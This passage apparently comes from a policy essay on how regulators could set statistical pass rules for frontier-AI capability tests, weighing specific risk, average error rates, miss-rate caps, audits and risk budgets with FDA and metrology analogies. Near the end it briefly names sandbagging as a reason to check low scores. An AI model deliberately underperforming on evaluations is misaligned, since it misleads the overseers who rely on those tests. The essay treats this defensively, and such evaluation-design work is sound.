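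Capability tests are probably cheap compared with the value of passing them. Suppose an evaluation costs $10 million and a pass is worth $1 billion to the developer because it avoids delay and extra safeguards. Holding the share of wrong passes to 5% would then require a τ of 0.05%. In the running example, that means an acceptance limit of 83.5, which a model with a true capability of 90 would meet only 10% of the time. The method also relies on developers being free not to take the test. If the law requires them to test every frontier model, taking the test is not evidence of what they believe.

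A regulator that wants to use specific risk will therefore have to set the prior itself or appoint someone independent to do so. It could choose a cautious prior. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) discusses this option for drug trials. A "skeptical prior" gives little probability to large benefits, for example because several similar drugs have failed. The equivalent in a capability test gives more probability to capabilities over the threshold. With a prior mean of 100 in the running example, the acceptance limit falls to 90.8, and a model with a true capability of 90 passes 56% of the time instead of 75%.

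### The case for controlling an average

A regulator applies one rule to many models, so it has reason to care about how well the rule performs overall. Bates and colleagues note that guarantees about repeated use are particularly natural for a tool that many people apply to many problems. Supporters of global or conditional risk can also argue that such a rule is fixed before anyone sees a result, treats developers alike and can be audited.

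Fixing the rule in advance prevents people from choosing the one that gives the answer they want. Zumbrun and colleagues warn that letting customers pick a rule afterwards ("give me whatever passes") compromises a laboratory's impartiality. Kaur wants AI developers to register their decision criteria before deciding on deployment. Kaur compares the field to medicine before thalidomide, when regulators took the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety.

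This is a good argument for fixing the rule in advance, but not for preferring averages, because evaluators can fix a cap on specific risk in advance too. In the running example, once they have chosen the prior and the 5% cap, they can publish the acceptance limit of 93.3 before the test.

It is harder to decide what counts as treating developers equally. Suppose two developers' models both score 92, but the evaluators use a prior mean of 80 for the first and 110 for the second, because the second developer's earlier models were more capable. The specific risks are 1% and 16%, so under a 5% cap the first model passes and the second fails. The second developer could complain that its model did equally well on the test. But passing both would expose the public to 16 times as much risk from the second model as from the first. The people at risk have no stake in which company made the model,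 so holding both models to the same risk cap seems the better standard when there is good evidence that the priors should differ. Without that evidence, a common prior for all developers gives models with the same score the same specific risk and the same decision, as long as the tests are equally precise.

Either way, developers need to use the same threshold. If one company's threshold is twice as permissive as another's, a 5% risk of exceeding it means something different at each company. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing common thresholds for misuse on expected harm. It suggests a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, with important uncertainties, but finds that biological risk still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, which are a key input.

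#### A population that responds to the rule

Global consumer's risk is an average over a population, and the population of frontier models is small and changes quickly. The decision rule can also change that population. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, point out that a lower standard of evidence gives companies a reason to run more trials of drugs that are less likely to work.

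A simple example in their 2023 paper shows how large this effect can be. Only 1% of companies have a promising drug, which has an 80% chance of being effective. The others know that theirs don't work. A trial costs 1 unit and approval is worth 100. When the probability of approving an ineffective drug is just under 1%, only the companies with promising drugs run trials, and about 3% of approvals are wrong. When that probability is just over 1%, a trial is worth the cost even for a useless drug, so every company runs one and about 93% of approvals are wrong. A regulator that had estimated its error rate from past applicants would not have predicted this increase.

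Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also model an applicant that responds to the approval standard. They find that the regulator can calculate a critical standard, and that its errors follow a clear pattern on each side of it. For AI, a looser acceptance limit could encourage developers to seek a pass for models they would otherwise have released with stronger safeguards. The share of wrong passes would then rise by more than a calculation based on the models submitted under the old limit would predict.

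Even if the population of models did not change, the average risk could be low while the risk for a marginal model was high, as in the simulations by Soloff and colleagues. A regulator can always fail the riskiest model that would otherwise pass, so a low average is no reason to pass it.

### What an audit can show

Suppose a regulator has passed 20 models and nobody has found any of them to be over the threshold. If 5% of passes are wrong, the chance of a clean record is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 82%. The record is only about 2.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so it is weak evidence of which rate is right. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of passes are wrong takes about 300 clean passes. At 20 passes a year, that would take 15 years, during which the models and tests would change many times.

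These figures hold only if auditors can recognise a false pass. According to OIML's edition of JCGM 106, that takes a separate and much more precise measurement. For AI, the closest equivalent is to keep the passed models and test them again later with better tools and larger token budgets. If the second test catches only half of the false passes, an audit of 20 passed models has a 60% chance of finding no false passes even when 5% of passes are false.

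The passes are also not independent. Kaur uses a standard correction for related test prompts, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. The same correction can be applied roughly to related models. If the 20 passes came from four developers with five models each, and the correlation among each developer's models were 0.3, they would provide about as much information as nine independent passes.

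Auditors can show that a rule is bad much faster than they can confirm that it is good. With a 5% cap on specific risk in the running example, the average risk of a passed model is 0.7%, so evaluators should expect 0.13 false passes among 20. If the stated risks were right and the errors independent, the chance of two or more false passes would be under 1%. Two confirmed false passes would therefore be strong evidence that the prior is bad or that the tests share an error. This check works best if evaluators publish the specific risk of each model they pass, because auditors can then compare the sum of those risks with the number of false passes they find. The need for audits is thus partly a reason to control specific risk.

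Auditors can also check whether evaluators followed the plan and reported every test, but only if they get the raw results. Kaur looked at nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur also argues that independent evaluation is needed because better methods cannot remove a developer's conflict of interest.

### The case for capping the miss rate

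A cap on the miss rate is the hardest for a developer to argue down, because it doesn't require a prior. In the running example, a 5% cap gives the same acceptance limit of 91.8 no matter how safe the developer believes its model is. Drug regulators have long relied on this kind of guarantee. According to the FDA, conventional trials almost always limit the chance of wrongly finding a benefit to 2.5%.

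The guarantee also holds when there are several thresholds. Suppose a release requires passing four capability tests, each with a 5% cap on the miss rate. A model over any one threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all four. Specific risks, however, accumulate across tests. If a model that passed all four has an independent 5% chance of being over each threshold, it has about a 19% chance of being over at least one.

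Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With four tests, each is allowed an error of 1.25%, and the acceptance limit is 88.8. A regulator would need such a correction if each pass had its own consequence, such as removing one safeguard, and it wanted to limit the chance of making any mistake. It wouldn't need one just to limit the chance of releasing a model that should have failed.

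A cap on the miss rate doesn't determine how likely a passed model is to be dangerous. In an example from Kaur, two red-teaming campaigns each get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and so miss 10%. The first campaign also gets harmful output from 10% of acceptable models, and the second from 85%. Suppose the evaluators thought beforehand that the model was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. If the first campaign found no harmful output, there would still be a 10% chance that the model was unsafe. If the second found none, the chance would be 40%, because that campaign hardly distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones.

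A developer can also influence the miss rate without mentioning a prior, by choosing test conditions that make it easier to pass, such as a low token cap. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests generally can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### One release and a year of releases

A developer decides on one release at a time and usually knows more about the model than anyone else. Controlling specific risk lets it use all of that knowledge. But the developer should not choose the risk cutoff, because it receives most of the benefit from a pass while other people bear much of the harm from a false pass. Suppose a false pass is 99 times as bad for society as a false fail, which makes the right cutoff 1%. If the developer bears all the harm from a false fail but only a tenth of the harm from a false pass, the best cutoff for the developer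 is 9.2%.

A regulator makes many such decisions. The expected number of false passes is the sum of the specific risks of the models it passes, even if the errors are related. But the chance of at least one false pass depends on how the errors are related, and the table assumes they are independent.

| Risk of each of 20 passes | Expected false passes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 64% |
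| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.25% | 0.05 | 5% |

A regulator that passed 20 models a year, each with a 5% risk of being dangerous, would probably pass a dangerous one in the first year. To hold the yearly chance of that to about 5%, it could accept a risk of only about 0.25% for each model it passed.

In the running example, capping each model's risk at 0.25% lowers the acceptance limit to 86.8. Conforming models that fail the test (false fails) would then make up 45% of all models, compared with 23% under a 5% cap. Reducing the measurement uncertainty from 5 points to 2 would prevent more false fails than loosening the cap to 5%. The regulator could keep the 0.25% cap with an acceptance limit of 94.7, and false fails would drop to 16% of all models.

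The table also overstates the danger of a 5% cap, because most passing models have risks well below 5%. At the running example's average of 0.7%, 20 passes have a 12% chance of including at least one false pass. A regulator could therefore set a yearly risk budget instead of assuming that every pass is at the cap. It might allow an expected 0.2 false passes a year and count each passing model's specific risk toward that limit. Twenty passes at the average risk would use about two-thirds of the budget, while four at 5% would use all of it.

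The budget works better as a warning than as a cutoff. If the total rises too fast, the regulator can require more precise tests or lower the cap for everyone from a set date. Failing every model once the budget ran out would be a mistake, because a model could pass in March and an identical one fail in November, and developers would rush to submit early. And when losses simply add up across models, the right decision about one doesn't depend on how many others have passed.

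### A combined rule

A regulator can base each decision on specific risk and still publish the error rates that supporters of the other approaches want. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) treats probabilities given the true quality and probabilities given the measurement as complementary.

The FDA's draft guidance, a close precedent, describes three ways to set the standard for success in a Bayesian drug trial. A company can limit the chance of a positive result for an ineffective drug, which is like capping the miss rate. It can require a high enough posterior probability that the drug works, which is like capping specific risk. Or it can minimise the expected loss from wrong decisions. When the decision is based on the posterior probability, the guidance still recommends calculating how the trial would perform under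 a range of plausible priors.

The FDA already has experience with informative priors. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection. The analysis of Rebyota's main trial formally incorporated data from an earlier trial of the same product.

#### Before the test

In the running example, the regulator would first publish the threshold (100), the prior (mean 90, standard deviation 10) and the highest permitted specific risk (5%). It would also specify the testing conditions and when a developer may test again. The prior should have a documented basis. Göb and colleagues reject arbitrary conjecture and recommend estimating the prior from past data or, failing that, from interviews or panels with experts.

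These choices give the acceptance limit of 93.3. The regulator would then publish how often models of different capabilities would pass:

| True capability | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80 | 99.6% |
| 90 | 75% |
| 95 | 37% |
| 100 (at the threshold) | 9% |
| 105 | 1% |
| 110 | 0.04% |

It would also publish what happens if the prior is wrong. The FDA calls the prior used for the decision the "analysis prior" and those used to explore the design "design priors". Here the analysis prior stays the same, so the acceptance limit does too, while the true population varies:

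| True population mean | Models that pass | Share of passes that are wrong | Specific risk at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 62% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 100 | 27% | 2.9% | 12% |
| 110 | 7% | 8.9% | 23% |

If a population mean of 110 is plausible, the regulator should choose a more pessimistic prior before testing starts. It could also cap the acceptance limit at 91.8, which would hold the miss rate at the threshold to 5% whatever the prior. A developer that argued successfully for an optimistic prior could not then raise the limit above 91.8. A pessimistic prior could still lower the limit, and one with a standard deviation of 10 would do so if its mean exceeded about 96.

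Under the ceiling, a model that scored 92.5 would fail although its specific risk was 3.7%, and a model with a true capability of 90 would pass 64% of the time instead of 75%. These drawbacks seem worth accepting while nobody has a well-tested way to choose priors for frontier models.

#### After the test

Suppose a model scores 91. Its specific risk is 2%, so it passes, and the regulator adds 0.02 to the year's total. If the evaluators then find an error and correct the score to 94, its specific risk rises to 6.4% and the model fails.

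The plan also needs a rule for suspiciously low scores. The FDA advises companies to plan for results that are notably inconsistent with the prior. In the running example, only about 2% of models would score below 68, so the plan could require evaluators to check for refusals, sandbagging and broken tools before passing a model that scores that low.

Evidence from outside the test creates the most room for manipulation, because someone who wants a model to pass can usually find a reassuring fact after a bad score. The plan could therefore let late evidence turn a pass into a fail, but require a new test that counts all the earlier results to turn a fail into a pass. This rule would sometimes delay a safe model. Under it, a staff survey like the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.5 could help a model pass only if the plan had specified, before the survey, how much each possible result would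 change the odds.
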